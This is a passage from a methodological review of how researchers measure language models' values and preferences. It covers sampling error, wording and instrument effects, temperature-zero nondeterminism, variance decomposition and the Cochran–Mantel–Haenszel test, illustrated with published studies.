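| 5 | 22 points | 13 points | 45% |
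| 20 | 11 points | 7 points | 14% |
| 100 | 5 points | 3 points | 3% |

Five runs can show that a model's answers vary, but five identical answers don't rule out variation. A model that says yes 80% of the time will give five yeses in a row about a third of the time.

The validity-guided workflow suggests 5 to 100 runs, or sampling until the 95% confidence interval for the mean narrows to a set width, such as ±0.2 on a five-point scale. Reaching ±0.2 takes about 96 runs if the answers have a standard deviation of 1, and about 24 if it is 0.5. This stopping rule needs a minimum number of runs, because three identical answers would give an interval of zero width and end the sampling too early.

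When there are more than two possible answers, researchers often summarise the spread by its entropy:

$$H=-\sum_a p(a)\log_2 p(a)$$

With two options, entropy is 1 bit for an even split, 0.72 bits for a split of 80 to 20, and zero if the answer never varies. Estimates from a few runs are too low on average, which makes a model look more certain than it is. A model that answers by coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, but the average estimate is 0.83 bits from five runs and 0.96 bits from twenty.

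This bias can also distort comparisons between models. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026) studies how cues in a prompt change models' answers to moral dilemmas. It first measures how each model's answers are distributed over a seven-point scale without any cue, using token probabilities where it can and 20 samples for Claude Sonnet 4.5. If a model's answers were spread evenly over the seven points, 20 samples would understate the entropy by about 0.2 bits out of 2.8. Claude could therefore look slightly more certain than the other models only because its distribution was estimated from samples.

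### First-token probabilities and written answers

If a model's answer is a single word or letter, a researcher with access to token probabilities can read the answer distribution from one call, without sampling error, instead of estimating it from hundreds. The researcher adds up the probabilities of all the tokens that begin the same answer, such as "Yes" and "yes". This isn't always possible because many providers reveal only the most likely tokens (the top 20 in OpenAI's case), as Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues (2025) point out in *Survey Response Generation*.

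A more serious problem is that the most likely first letter may not be the answer the model goes on to write. *My Answer is C* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2024) compared the two on 414 opinion questions with six models. They differed 66% of the time for Llama 2 7B and 13% for Llama 2 70B. The first-token method compares the probabilities of A, B and C, even when the reply opens with "Sure" or turns out to be a refusal. When the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", this method picked C about 85% of the time for Llama 2 70B, although the model's written answers were spread more evenly.

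Written answers were also steadier than first tokens when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options. Under the least restrictive instructions, the entropy of Llama 2 7B's choices over ten orders was 1.19 when measured by first token and 0.41 when measured by written answer. Some of that steadiness may have come from refusals, since the model declined up to half the questions and a refusal doesn't depend on the order of the options. Mixtral was an exception: its first tokens were steadier than its written answers.

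Newer models' answers still vary with how the options are presented. Ahnert and colleagues had ten open-weight models predict how people would answer political surveys, and presented the options in four ways, with or without letters and in the original or reversed order. They measured agreement across the four versions with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, kappa was 0.27 when answers were taken from first-token probabilities, 0.74 when the software allowed only valid options, and 0.76 when the models answered freely and then classified their own replies.

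When a model reasons before answering, the first token of its output is the start of the reasoning. Ahnert and colleagues instead read the probabilities at the first token after the reasoning, but these reflect only one line of reasoning. Suppose that in 60% of runs, a model's reasoning about euthanasia settles on the patient's autonomy, and it then answers yes with probability 0.98. In the other 40%, the reasoning settles on the pressure on vulnerable people, and the probability of yes is 0.03. The model answers yes 60% of the time overall, but the token probabilities from any single run would make its answer look nearly certain.

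Switching the reasoning off doesn't recover the 60% either. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) distinguishes the probability of an answer without reasoning from its average probability over all the reasoning a model might write. The two can differ, and only the average describes a model used with reasoning on.

Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, measured how early in a model's reasoning the outcome becomes fixed, although they studied refusals of requests, not answers about values. They sampled eight lines of reasoning for each prompt, cut each one off at various points, and generated eight final responses from each cut. On a scale where coin flips would score 0.875, the variation between those responses was below 0.2 when only the first fifth of the reasoning was kept. Depending on the model and the type of request, 70–97% of prompts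 had the same majority outcome with reasoning on or off, so the prompt often determines the outcome. If answers about values behave similarly, a researcher who keeps one line of reasoning and resamples only the ending will miss most of the variation. Each run should include new reasoning from the start.

### What temperature zero hides

Many researchers set the temperature to zero to remove sampling noise. Lee (2026), in *Measuring the Authority Stack of AI Systems*, did so to isolate "structural preferences" from random variation. But this only hides how close each choice was, because the model's probabilities stay the same.

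Even at temperature zero, a model's output can change from one call to the next. Computers round the results of arithmetic, so the order in which they add numbers matters. With three significant digits, (100 + 0.4) + 0.4 comes to 100, because rounding removes each 0.4 in turn, whereas 100 + (0.4 + 0.4) comes to 101. *The Token Not Taken* (2026), drawing on Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, explains that a server processes requests from many users in batches, and that the size of the batch can alter the order of the additions. The calculation may be repeatable for a given batch, but users don't control which batch their request joins.

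The resulting differences are tiny and matter only when the two leading tokens are almost tied, when a change in the last digits can reverse their order (*How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?*, 2026). Every later token depends on the changed text, so a near-tie early in a long piece of reasoning can lead to a different final answer. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) tested models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of hardware and batch size. The variation almost disappeared when the computers stored numbers with 32 bits instead of 16. Researchers who run their own models can also use software that gives the same result in any batch, though the average slowdown was 34% in LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025).

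A temperature of 1 also does not guarantee that answers will vary. In *Knowing But Not Doing* (2026), four models chose among actions that represented different values, and the overall distribution of their choices hardly changed across three temperatures. Individual answers could still have changed in ways that cancelled out.

Huang's results suggest that steady answers can come from a weak preference. Huang put 20 moral dilemmas to ten recent models in 23 configurations, always at a temperature of 1. Rating scales gave each model's stance on each dilemma, $\theta$, from −1 to 1. Leaving out the effects of question form, Huang's model for the probability of choosing one side is

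$$p=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\theta/s}}$$

where $s$ describes how gradually the choice changes as the stance does. The fitted values of $s$ ranged from 0.03 to 0.95. With the same mild stance of 0.2, a model at the low end would choose that side 99.9% of the time and a model at the high end 55% of the time. Near-perfect repetition can thus reflect a sharp link between ratings and choices instead of a strong view.

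### Repeatable answers that depend on the wording

Suppose a model says yes 98% of the time to "Do you think that euthanasia is morally acceptable?" and 4% of the time to "In your view, is euthanasia morally acceptable?" Two runs of the same wording agree 96% of the time for the first question and 92% for the second, but a run of the first agrees with a run of the second only 6% of the time. A researcher who used only one wording would report excellent retest reliability without learning that the other wording usually gets the opposite answer.

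Scherrer and colleagues built this distinction into their measures. Each scenario had six question forms, made from three answer formats and two orders of the options. The entropy of the average distribution $\bar p$ over a set of forms $Z$ splits exactly into two parts:

$$H(\bar p)=\underbrace{\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z}H(p_z)}_{\text{uncertainty within a form}}+\underbrace{\frac{1}{|Z|}\sum_{z}\mathrm{KL}(p_z\,\|\,\bar p)}_{\text{inconsistency between forms}}$$

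where $p_z$ is the distribution under form $z$, and KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far it lies from the average. In the euthanasia example, the total is almost exactly 1 bit, of which 0.19 is uncertainty and 0.81 is inconsistency.

Most of the 28 models gave fairly certain answers to any one question form, but only some kept the same answer across forms. Three small OpenAI models were certain but inconsistent even on the clear scenarios, while several small models from Google and BigScience were consistent but uncertain. Small samples can't explain the inconsistency, because with five samples per form, a model choosing at random between two answers would show about 0.14 bits of it, well below the 0.4 that Scherrer and colleagues used as their threshold. However, changing the answer format changes how the answer is measured as well as how the question is worded, so their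 inconsistency score combines both effects.

Lee's study shows a similar gap in newer models. Eight models chose between pairs of values, such as security and self-direction, in dilemmas set in fields like medicine and defence. When Lee repeated a subset after three to four weeks, the models made the same choice 91.7–98.6% of the time. But they made the same choice across all five variants of a dilemma only 57.4–69.2% of the time.

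Those percentages aren't directly comparable, since five answers have more chances to differ than two. Random variation that leaves two answers agreeing 91.7% of the time would leave five agreeing at least 80% of the time, so most of the gap remains. Lee attributes the gap to framing, but each model wrote its own story for every variant, and the stories may have raised different moral considerations. At least three of the five choices always matched, which Lee also takes as evidence of real preferences, but this is guaranteed when there are only two options.

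### Why averages repeat better than single answers

*The Ethics Engine* (2025) argues that extensive repeated sampling is unnecessary. Ten runs of a questionnaire gave nearly identical responses, often with standard deviations below 0.1 on a seven-point scale, even between temperatures of 0 and 1. If those figures describe scores averaged over a questionnaire, single answers could vary much more. For example, if 40 answers vary independently, each with a standard deviation of about 0.63, their average has a standard deviation of 0.1.

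In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 50 models 45 psychological questionnaires at a temperature of 1, sending each item in a separate request. Three items appeared twice with identical prompts, which produced 139 usable pairs of answers. The two answers matched exactly in 70.5% of pairs, and their pooled correlation was .550. Another 35 items appeared in more than one questionnaire with the same response scale, although the instructions could differ. When the researchers averaged each model's answers to these items, the two sets of averages correlated at .915.

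If the random deviations are independent, averaging 35 answers cuts the noise variance to one thirty-fifth. But that alone wouldn't raise the correlation. If each model's stable tendency on one item were unrelated to its tendencies on the others, averaging would shrink the variance of those tendencies by the same factor, and the correlation would stay at .550. It rises only if models that score high on one item also tend to score high on others.

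If the figure of .550 held for all 35 items, a modest average correlation between the stable tendencies, about .23, would be enough to produce the observed .915. Plisiecki and colleagues do find a broad dimension along which the models differ, though that dimension needn't be a value. The figure of .550 is uncertain because it rests on three items from two anxiety questionnaires.

An average over many questions can therefore be reliable even when the individual answers are not. A researcher can use it to compare models' general tendencies, but finding out what a model will say about euthanasia takes more runs of that question, because answers about other topics can't replace them.

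The amount of noise also depends on which feature of the answers a researcher scores. *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks* collected 100 samples from each of 12 models for each of ten prompts that asked for uses for a plastic bottle. The task tests creativity, not values, but few studies have measured run-to-run variance with so many samples per prompt.

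| Source of variance | Originality of ideas | Number of ideas |
|---|---|---|
| Model | 40.9% | 51.3% |
| Prompt | 36.4% | 4.2% |
| Repeated runs | 10.6% | 33.7% |

Interactions between models and prompts account for most of the remainder. For the same replies, noise made up about three times as large a share of the total variance when the researchers counted the ideas as when they rated their originality. For the number of ideas, about 66% of the variance in single replies would recur in new runs, and averaging five replies to each prompt would raise that to about 91%.

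### One respondent or a population

When a model answers yes 60% of the time, a researcher can treat it as one respondent who leans towards yes, or as a stand-in for a population in which 60% of people would say yes. Scherrer and colleagues took the first approach. Ahnert and colleagues took the second, giving models descriptions of real survey participants and comparing the simulated answers with the participants' own.

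Whether the spread of answers is a flaw depends on the study's aim. A simulated population should vary as much as the real one. *Beyond Averages* (2026) found that reasoning made models worse at matching this variation because it narrowed the distribution of their answers. It recommends asking for direct answers when the aim is to reproduce human diversity. In a study of the model's own values, the narrower distribution isn't an error if people will use the model with reasoning switched on.

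Researchers simulating a population can also ask a model to write down the whole distribution of answers. *Improving the Distributional Alignment of LLMs using Supervision* (2025) averages three such estimates and compares the result with counting five single answers, which can only produce multiples of 20%. *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (2026) applied both approaches to choices of travel destination. Repeated single choices were concentrated on very few places, whereas a stated distribution covered 34 or 35. The paper concludes that single choices show which destination the model would pick, while stated distributions show its beliefs about probabilities. A stated distribution therefore cannot replace repeated runs when the question is what the model itself would choose.

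In studies of a model's own values, it is usually better to treat the model as one respondent. Its repeated runs aren't like a crowd of people, because the split between their answers depends on the temperature setting. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 turns a 60/40 split into a 69/31 split, even though the model itself hasn't changed.

More runs can't make up for having too few questions. Huang collected 1.35 million answers, but the main analysis had only 18 dilemmas, and Huang calculated the margins of error by resampling those dilemmas.

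## Studies that vary the wording and the instrument

Repeated runs of one prompt can't show whether a model would answer differently if asked another way. Two studies tested this. Moore and colleagues found large models mostly consistent, while Khan and colleagues found models' survey answers unstable. These findings can both be right, because the studies changed different things and judged the changes by different standards.

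### Paraphrases and answer formats

Moore and colleagues had GPT-4 write questions on more than 300 topics, with about five paraphrases of each. Two of the researchers checked 657 English paraphrases on controversial topics and found only three that changed the meaning. For each wording, the team recorded the probabilities that a model gave to the answer options and measured how far these lay from a common centre. With two options, the resulting score runs from 0, when the probabilities never change, to about 0.46, when the model switches from 100% yes to 100% no.

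Khan and colleagues' survey experiment varied the instrument by changing the order and format of the answer options, without paraphrasing anything. A model could easily give the same answer to five paraphrases of a question but a different answer when the options are reversed.

The studies also use different human baselines. Khan and colleagues used the standard deviation between countries' average answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1. But country averages differ much less than individuals do. Moore and colleagues compared models with individuals who had answered every paraphrase of the same question. A model could shift by more than the typical difference between countries and still be as consistent as one person.

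However, the comparison with individuals favors the models. Each person gave one answer per paraphrase, which counted as a probability of 1. Someone with no view who flipped a coin each time would usually get a high inconsistency score, while a model that gave "yes" a probability of 50% under every wording would score zero. The model scores leave out variation between runs, which makes sense for isolating the effect of wording, but the human scores include it.

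The same feature may help explain why base models, which have learned to predict text but haven't yet been trained as assistants, were, surprisingly, mostly more consistent than their chat versions. For related questions on the same topic, inconsistency ranged from 0.07 to 0.20 for the base version of Llama 3 and from 0 to 0.45 for the chat version. When a base model spreads its probabilities fairly evenly over the options, that leaves less room for inconsistency.

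Alhetelah and Ahmad (2026), in *Measuring LLMs’ Sensitivity to Paraphrased Opinion Prompt*, asked five models 200 opinion questions at temperature zero, with five paraphrases of each question. The models had to answer "Yes", "No" or "Neither". For the three most consistent models (DeepSeek Reasoner, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet), about 90% of the answers matched the majority answer for the same question.

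That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because a model that ignored the question and said yes at random 90% of the time would also score 90%. A coin flip would score 69%. Cohen's kappa is more informative because it corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Between original questions and their paraphrases, kappa was 0.64 to 0.67 for the three most consistent models but only about 0.31 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 70B. Those two also gave the same answer as each other 93% of the time, as one would expect if both said yes to most questions.

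Some of the remaining inconsistency may be reasonable. One question is whether higher education should be free for students, and its paraphrase is whether it would be fair to make university accessible without financial burden. Someone who favours grants for poorer students could answer no to the first and yes to the second. Only one of the two researchers checked the paraphrases, and a stricter reader might have rejected this one.

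Scoring can also create apparent sensitivity to wording. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 prompt templates. Much of the variation between templates came from scoring methods that compared option probabilities or required an exact match. The variation shrank substantially when another model judged whether the replies were correct.

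*In other words*, a five-day project on 14 models, compared the effect of rewording with the variation between runs. It ran each original prompt 20 times and each of 26 variations four times, on tests of honesty, persuasion and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). On the sycophancy test, rewording changed nearly every model's score by more than repetition did. The evidence for such an effect was weaker on the other two tests, and few variations consistently raised or lowered the scores. The project used only two or three original prompts per test, so it couldn't show whether the effects would recur on other questions.

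### Results that depend on the researcher's choices

Khan and colleagues also tested a less direct measure of values. They rewrote cover letters to express contrasting cultural values, such as individualism and collectivism, and asked models to judge 600 pairs. They varied whether the model rated the letters together or separately, how many points the scale had, whether the model had to give reasons first, and whether it acted as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. Each change significantly shifted the ratings on at least three of six cultural dimensions.

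Changing the role is a change of context as this report uses the term, though Khan and colleagues treat it as trivial. A career coach and a hiring manager might reasonably look for different things in a letter. Counting differences between a model's judgments in these two roles as instability assumes that the model should judge letters the same way in every role.

Khan and colleagues' clearest example of an instrument effect concerns the value of human lives. Mazeika and colleagues had reported, based on forced choices between two outcomes, that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries more than lives in others. When Khan and colleagues had GPT-4o compare 11 countries on a four-point scale with no midpoint, it again favoured some over others. When they used a five-point scale that allowed "no preference", GPT-4o chose that option in every comparison.

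The comparison shows that the forced choices alone are not evidence of a strong preference, but it doesn't settle which result describes the model better. GPT-4o may be indifferent and break ties in some way when it has to choose. It may have a slight preference that is too weak to appear when a neutral answer is available. Or its training may have taught it to declare all lives equal whenever it can, without affecting what it does in other tasks.

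A *specification curve* shows how far a result depends on such decisions. The researcher lists all the defensible options for each decision, runs the study with every combination and plots the results from smallest to largest. Crainic, Yee and Koh did this in *The Prompt Is the Analytic Choice* for models that play survey respondents. They took three questions from the 2024 American National Election Studies and varied the model, persona, framing, tone, temperature and number of examples in the prompt, for a total of 2,592 cells.

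The difference between simulated partisans pointed the same way in 95%, 95% and 83% of cases on the three questions, but its size was less reliable. On the well-posed questions, it was 1.71 to 2.17 times the gap among real respondents. Framing explained 16% of the variance on gun control, compared with 6.5% for the choice of model, but on the other two questions the choice of model mattered most. The effect of framing on one topic is therefore a poor guide to its effect on another.

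Sometimes an effect even reverses direction when the configuration of the experiment changes. *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents* (2026) studied anchoring, in which a number mentioned earlier pulls a later estimate toward it. Across 2,430 configurations, the results ranged from a reversed effect, to no effect, to one stronger than people typically show. A researcher could defend either conclusion about whether models are prone to anchoring by choosing which configurations to report.

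### A noise-to-signal ratio for survey answers

Nguyen and Ahmad (2026), in *Measurement Validity in LLM Cultural Alignment*, combined the effects of runs and wordings in a single figure. They gave 12 models ten survey questions, on subjects such as happiness, national pride and whether abortion is justifiable. The questions stayed the same, but the instructions before them came in 30 versions, made from three tones (neutral, friendly and combative) and ten descriptions of the respondent, such as "a typical person" or "a world citizen". For model $m$ and question $q$, the noise-to-signal ratio is

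$$\text{NSR}(m,q)=\frac{\sigma_{\text{seed}}(m,q)+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}(m,q)}{\sigma_{\text{culture}}(q)}$$

where $\sigma_{\text{seed}}$ is the standard deviation over ten runs of one prompt, $\sigma_{\text{prompt}}$ is the standard deviation over the 30 prompts, and $\sigma_{\text{culture}}$ is the standard deviation of the models' average answers. A ratio above 1 means that a model's own answers vary more than the models differ from one another. This happened for 49 of the 117 model–question pairs that had enough answers, or 42%.

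Nguyen and Ahmad also placed the models on the Inglehart–Welzel cultural map, which political scientists use to compare countries on two axes, survival versus self-expression and traditional versus secular values. Changing the tone moved Mistral 7B by up to 2.41 units, comparable to the distance between some countries, but moved Qwen2.5 3B by at most 0.11. Under the neutral tone, every model that answered enough questions fell in the self-expression half of the map. The models' general location therefore seems reliable, though their exact coordinates may not be.

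The ratio overstates the noise in several ways, one of which is adding standard deviations instead of variances. For independent sources, the combined standard deviation is $\sqrt{\sigma_{\text{seed}}^2+\sigma_{\text{prompt}}^2}$. Nguyen and Ahmad chose the plain sum as an upper bound. Applying the square-root formula to their published figures lowers the count from 49 pairs to 37.

The ratio can also count the same randomness twice. Nguyen and Ahmad ran GPT-4o at its default temperature and collected one answer per prompt, so the spread across prompts includes ordinary variation between runs. On the abortion question, GPT-4o's answers had a standard deviation of 1.03 over repeated runs and 0.98 over the 30 prompts. The different prompts may have had no effect, in which case the ratio should be 0.71 instead of the published 1.38. The open-weight models answered the prompts at temperature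 zero, which avoids this problem but can exaggerate the effect of wording on a model that is nearly indifferent between answers.

More importantly, the ratio treats predictable shifts as noise. Friendly and combative tones both moved the average model towards self-expression and secular values. A shift that all models share wouldn't affect comparisons between them, but it would affect a claim that a model is closer to Sweden than to Japan, because the countries' positions don't change. The ratio uses the same noise term for both kinds of claim.

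A recurring tone shift isn't noise in the sense used here, though it may not reflect values either. The combative prompts include instructions to answer frankly and decisively, which could lead a model to choose more extreme options. Some of the descriptions may also change the question, since a "world citizen" has good reason to report less national pride than a "typical person".

The denominator causes a different problem because it depends on which other models are in the study. When asked how justifiable homosexuality is, Claude Sonnet 4.6 departed from its reference answer under 25 of the other 29 prompts. Its ratio was still only 0.57 because the models differed widely from one another on this question. If they had all given similar answers, Claude would have failed the test with the same responses.

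The threshold also applies to a single answer, but researchers can average over many answers. If the variation is independent from prompt to prompt, averaging over 30 prompts divides its standard deviation by about 5.5, which would bring a ratio of 2 below 0.4. Averaging wouldn't remove the effect of tone, because the study included only three tones.

The ratio can't account for refusals. Llama 3.1 8B gave no usable answer to the questions about homosexuality and abortion under any of the 30 prompts. Nguyen and Ahmad excluded these model-question pairs because counting them as zero variance would have made refusal look like perfect reliability. They had also tried to avoid refusals by asking about "the role of God" instead of how important God is. That made the question the noisiest of the ten, with a median ratio of 1.45. When they restored the survey's wording, the median fell to 0.95.

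### Five instruments for the same preferences

Hung ran the most direct test of how much a measured preference depends on the instrument. The study tested eight models on 15 outcomes, such as shutdown, using five instruments, with five repeats of each combination. Three of the instruments measured choices, predicted choices and trading rates. The other two were *ramps*, in which a model could collect points only by accepting an outcome of increasing intensity. The score was the level at which the model stopped. One ramp described the intensity in numbers and the other in words.

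These scores have different units, so Hung standardised each model's scores on each instrument to have the same average and spread. Five of the eight models had complete data, and their variance divided as follows:

| Source | Variance | Share | What it represents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.1883 | 17.9% | Preferences that all models and instruments share |
| Model by outcome | 0.0279 | 2.7% | A model's distinctive preferences that recur in every format |
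| Instrument by outcome | 0.3124 | 29.7% | Changes in the order of outcomes that a format produces in every model |
| Model by instrument by outcome | 0.1963 | 18.6% | Changes in the order that a format produces in a particular model |
| Repeats | 0.3279 | 31.1% | Differences between runs of the same test |

Hung's figure of 87.6% is the three-way interaction's share of the two model-specific components:

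$$\frac{0.1963}{0.1963+0.0279}=0.876$$

This calculation excludes random variation between runs, which makes up 31.1% of the total variance. The two instrument effects add up to 48.3%. They would recur in new runs of the same formats, so adding runs can't average them away.

The generalizability coefficient shows how well the study measures a model's distinctive preferences. With five instruments and five repeats, it is

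$$\frac{0.0279}{0.0279+\dfrac{0.1963}{5}+\dfrac{0.3279}{25}}=0.348$$

With one instrument and one run, the coefficient falls to 0.0279 / 0.5521 = 0.051. Unlimited runs of one instrument would raise it only to 0.124. By the formula, reaching 0.80 with five repeats of each instrument would take 37.5 instruments, which is where Hung's estimate of about 38 comes from.

That estimate is very rough. The model-by-outcome component of 0.0279 has a standard error of about 0.016 by the usual approximation. The number of instruments required would be about 24 if the component were one standard error higher and about 88 if it were one standard error lower. The calculation also assumes that new instruments are drawn at random from the same population as these five.

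Limited data can make instruments appear to differ when they don't, so Hung simulated 200 studies of the same size in which each model had one fixed set of preferences that determined its scores on every instrument. The instrument share should have been zero, but imprecise scores raised it to 27.8% on average. It was below 36.5% in 95% of the simulations and never exceeded 44.2%. The observed share was 87.6%, and it stayed between 77.7% and 93.4% when Hung removed any one instrument, any one model, or four outcomes that didn't fit one of the ramps well. This is good evidence that the instruments really produce different results, but it doesn't show which of them, if any, measures a preference.

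Similar instruments gave more similar scores. Averaged over all eight models, the scores from choices and predicted choices had a correlation of 0.99, and those from the two ramps had a correlation of 0.86. Scores from choices had a correlation of only 0.01 with those from the numerical ramp and −0.29 with those from the verbal one. These last two figures are uncertain because there were only 15 outcomes, and a true correlation of 0.5 could plausibly produce the observed 0.01. The negative figure may also reflect a mistake in the direction of the verbal ramp, since Hung had to write the favourable half of its wording.

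The coefficient leaves out whatever the models have in common, so a model can have stable preferences even when its coefficient is low. The shared outcome component is almost seven times as large as the model-specific one. If the aim is to learn how one model ranks the outcomes rather than how it differs from other models, both components count as signal and both instrument effects count as error. The coefficient calculated from the same published figures is then 0.65 for five instruments with five repeats, and reaching 0.80 would take about 11 instruments instead of 38.

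Among the 15 outcomes, human oversight had the highest coefficient, 0.894, followed by criticism at 0.769 and the properties of a successor model at 0.746. The coefficient was zero for deletion of the model's weights, reduced computing power, leaving a distressing conversation and memory between conversations. A high coefficient means that models differ from one another in the same way across formats, whatever direction their preferences take. A zero could mean that formats disagree or that every model has the same stable preference. Each coefficient is based on only five models, so the ranking of the outcomes is far from certain.

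Missing answers also affected the results. Claude Opus 4.8 gave usable answers to 63.3% of the scored prompts and refused 18.4%. Hermes 3, a version of Llama 3.1 70B with different later training, gave usable answers to only 37.1%, often because its answers were too long or malformed. Refusals also depended on the instrument. The trading-rate format produced usable answers 71.9% of the time, compared with 92.3% for the verbal ramp.

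Hung's method needs a score in every cell, so the main analysis dropped Claude, Hermes and Llama. The remaining models had fairly similar preferences, with correlations of 0.62 to 0.95 between their average profiles. Similarity between models makes the model-by-outcome component smaller, which raises the instrument's share of the model-specific variance. That share might have been lower than 87.6% in a more varied group.

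Standardising the scores removes any overall effect of a model or an instrument, so the study can't show whether one format makes models more accepting of everything. It also stretches nearly flat profiles to the same spread as strongly varied ones. In the trading-rate format, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered exactly zero 96% of the time, so a few unusual answers determined its standardised profile. This can't explain the main result, since the instrument share was at least 81.3% whichever instrument Hung left out.

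Finally, each instrument had only one wording, so the differences that Hung attributes to format may partly come from the particular sentences used. A study would need several wordings of each instrument to separate the effect of format from that of wording.

### Stable differences under one format

Kriegmair and Wulff (2026), in *Machine individuality*, report a result that seems to point the other way. They had ten open-weight models rate more than 100,000 words on 14 scales, such as how positive a word is, how masculine or feminine, and how closely it relates to morality. Five runs of each prompt at a temperature of 1 produced 74.9 million ratings. For each scale, they fitted

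$$y_{ijk}=\mu+\tau_i+\beta_j+\iota_{ij}+\epsilon_{ijk}$$

where $y_{ijk}$ is the rating that model $j$ gives word $i$ on run $k$, and $\mu$ is the overall average. The term $\tau_i$ captures what the models agree on about a word, $\beta_j$ captures a model's tendency to give high or low ratings to everything, and $\epsilon_{ijk}$ is variation between runs. The remaining term, $\iota_{ij}$, is how far a model's view of a particular word departs from what the other terms predict.

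On average, this interaction between model and word accounted for 16.9% of the variance, ranging from 4.8% for ratings of how positive a word is to 34.0% for ratings of its association with gender. In simulated data with no interaction, the same analysis never attributed more than 0.033% to it. Models therefore have stable, distinctive ways of rating particular words, which neither random variation nor a general preference for high numbers can explain.

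This is compatible with Hung's results because Kriegmair and Wulff used one prompt template per scale. With a single format, we can't separate a model's lasting view of a word from its reaction to that word in that format, so $\iota_{ij}$ includes both. If Hung had used only one instrument, the model-by-outcome component of 2.7% and the three-way interaction of 18.6% would have merged into a model-specific component of 21.3%, and repeated runs would have confirmed that it was stable. Hung had to vary the instrument to find that about an eighth of it carried over to other formats. Nobody has yet made the equivalent split for the word ratings.

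Kriegmair and Wulff tested whether the differences carry over from one scale to another. They predicted a model's distinctive ratings on one scale from its distinctive ratings on the other 13, fitting the relationship on some words and checking it on the rest. They repeated this with other models' ratings as the predictors. On average, a model's own ratings explained 1.74 to 3.43 times as much variance as another model's did, depending on the model. The ratio doesn't show how accurate the predictions were, since 4% versus 2% gives the same ratio as 80% versus 40%.

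The test does help with the objection that the interaction may only reflect how models use the scale. The term $\beta_j$ removes a tendency to give high ratings, but not a tendency to use the ends of the scale. Two models could put all the words in the same order and still show a large interaction if one used the whole scale and the other stayed near the middle. But if models differed only in this way, another model's ratings would predict about as well as the model's own, and the ratio would be close to 1.

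A difference in how models understand words could pass the test more easily. If one model takes "bat" to mean the animal and another takes it to mean sports equipment, their ratings will differ on several scales. That difference would be stable, but it would not be a difference in values. The models also answered a short prompt with a single number on all 14 scales, so predicting ratings on one scale from the others is a much smaller step than Hung's move from choices to ramps.

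## Experiments that change the context and hold the question fixed

To find out whether a context has its own effect on a model's answers, researchers ask the same question in several contexts and measure how much the answers change. They compare this change with two baselines: how much the answers change after rewording the prompt without altering anything important, and how much they differ between repeated runs.

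The second baseline is necessary because runs from different contexts would often disagree even if the context had no effect. Suppose a model says yes with probability $p$ in one context and $p'$ in another. The disagreement between contexts, minus the average disagreement within them, is

$$\underbrace{p(1-p')+p'(1-p)}_{\text{different contexts}}-\underbrace{\big[p(1-p)+p'(1-p')\big]}_{\text{same context}}=(p-p')^2$$

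If a model has a 60% chance of answering yes in a news article and a 90% chance in a school essay, two runs from different contexts disagree 42% of the time. But two runs from the same context disagree 33% of the time on average, so changing the context adds only nine percentage points.

The same subtraction gives the effect of a rewording. Each context needs at least two wordings, so that an effect of the wording isn't mistaken for an effect of the context.

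### Comparing countries in five writing tasks

Trhlik and colleagues tested Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in two experiments. In the first, the models compared 15 countries, two at a time, on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has cooler people, and two had factual answers (which is more democratic and which has the higher life expectancy). Each model judged every pair 20 times in each order in each of five contexts, making 126,000 choices. In the second experiment, each model made 122,500 choices between 50 possible outcomes, such as receiving money or preventing a death. The two experiments produced over 1.2 million choices.

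Each prompt began with a line setting the task, such as writing a Reddit post. A line after the options instructed the model to reason within that task before choosing. The neutral context was the question alone. A writing task changes several things at once, including the formality, the audience and whose voice the model writes in, so the experiment can't show which of these causes a shift.

Trhlik and colleagues dropped the roughly 20% of country comparisons in which the winner changed with the order of the options. They then used the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test to check whether two contexts led to different winners.

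### How the Cochran–Mantel–Haenszel test works

The test combines many small comparisons into one. Suppose a model makes 20 choices for each of two country pairs while writing news articles, then another 20 for each pair while writing video scripts. For each pair, the researcher counts how often the model chooses the first country.

| Pair | Wins in news | Wins in video scripts | Expected in video scripts | Difference | Variance |
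|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brazil–Canada | 8 of 20 | 14 of 20 | 11 | +3 | 2.54 |
| India–Japan | 5 of 20 | 9 of 20 | 7 | +2 | 2.33 |

If the context made no difference, Brazil's 22 wins would split evenly between the two contexts, because each has 20 choices. The expected number in video scripts is therefore 11, and the actual number is 3 higher. The variance shows how much this difference would fluctuate by luck. For pair $k$, with $n_{1k}$ and $n_{2k}$ choices in the two contexts, $N_k$ choices in total and $m_k$ wins for the first country, it is

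$$V_k=\frac{n_{1k}\,n_{2k}\,m_k\,(N_k-m_k)}{N_k^2\,(N_k-1)}$$

The researcher adds up the differences, squares the sum and divides it by the total variance:

$$\chi^2=\frac{\left(\sum_k d_k\right)^2}{\sum_k V_k}=\frac{(3+2)^2}{2.54+2.33}=5.1$$

where $d_k$ is the difference for pair $k$. A result above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. Neither pair would reach that alone, since their separate values are 3.5 and 1.7, but together they do. Trhlik and colleagues combined all 105 pairs of countries in this way for each model, question and pair of contexts.

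Shifts in opposite directions cancel out, which is a drawback here because the order of the countries in a pair is arbitrary. If the researcher had counted Japan's wins instead of India's, the second difference would have been −2, and $\chi^2$ would have fallen to 0.2. The test can therefore miss a real change in the ranking, but the cancellation doesn't cause false alarms.

### What the counts of significant shifts show

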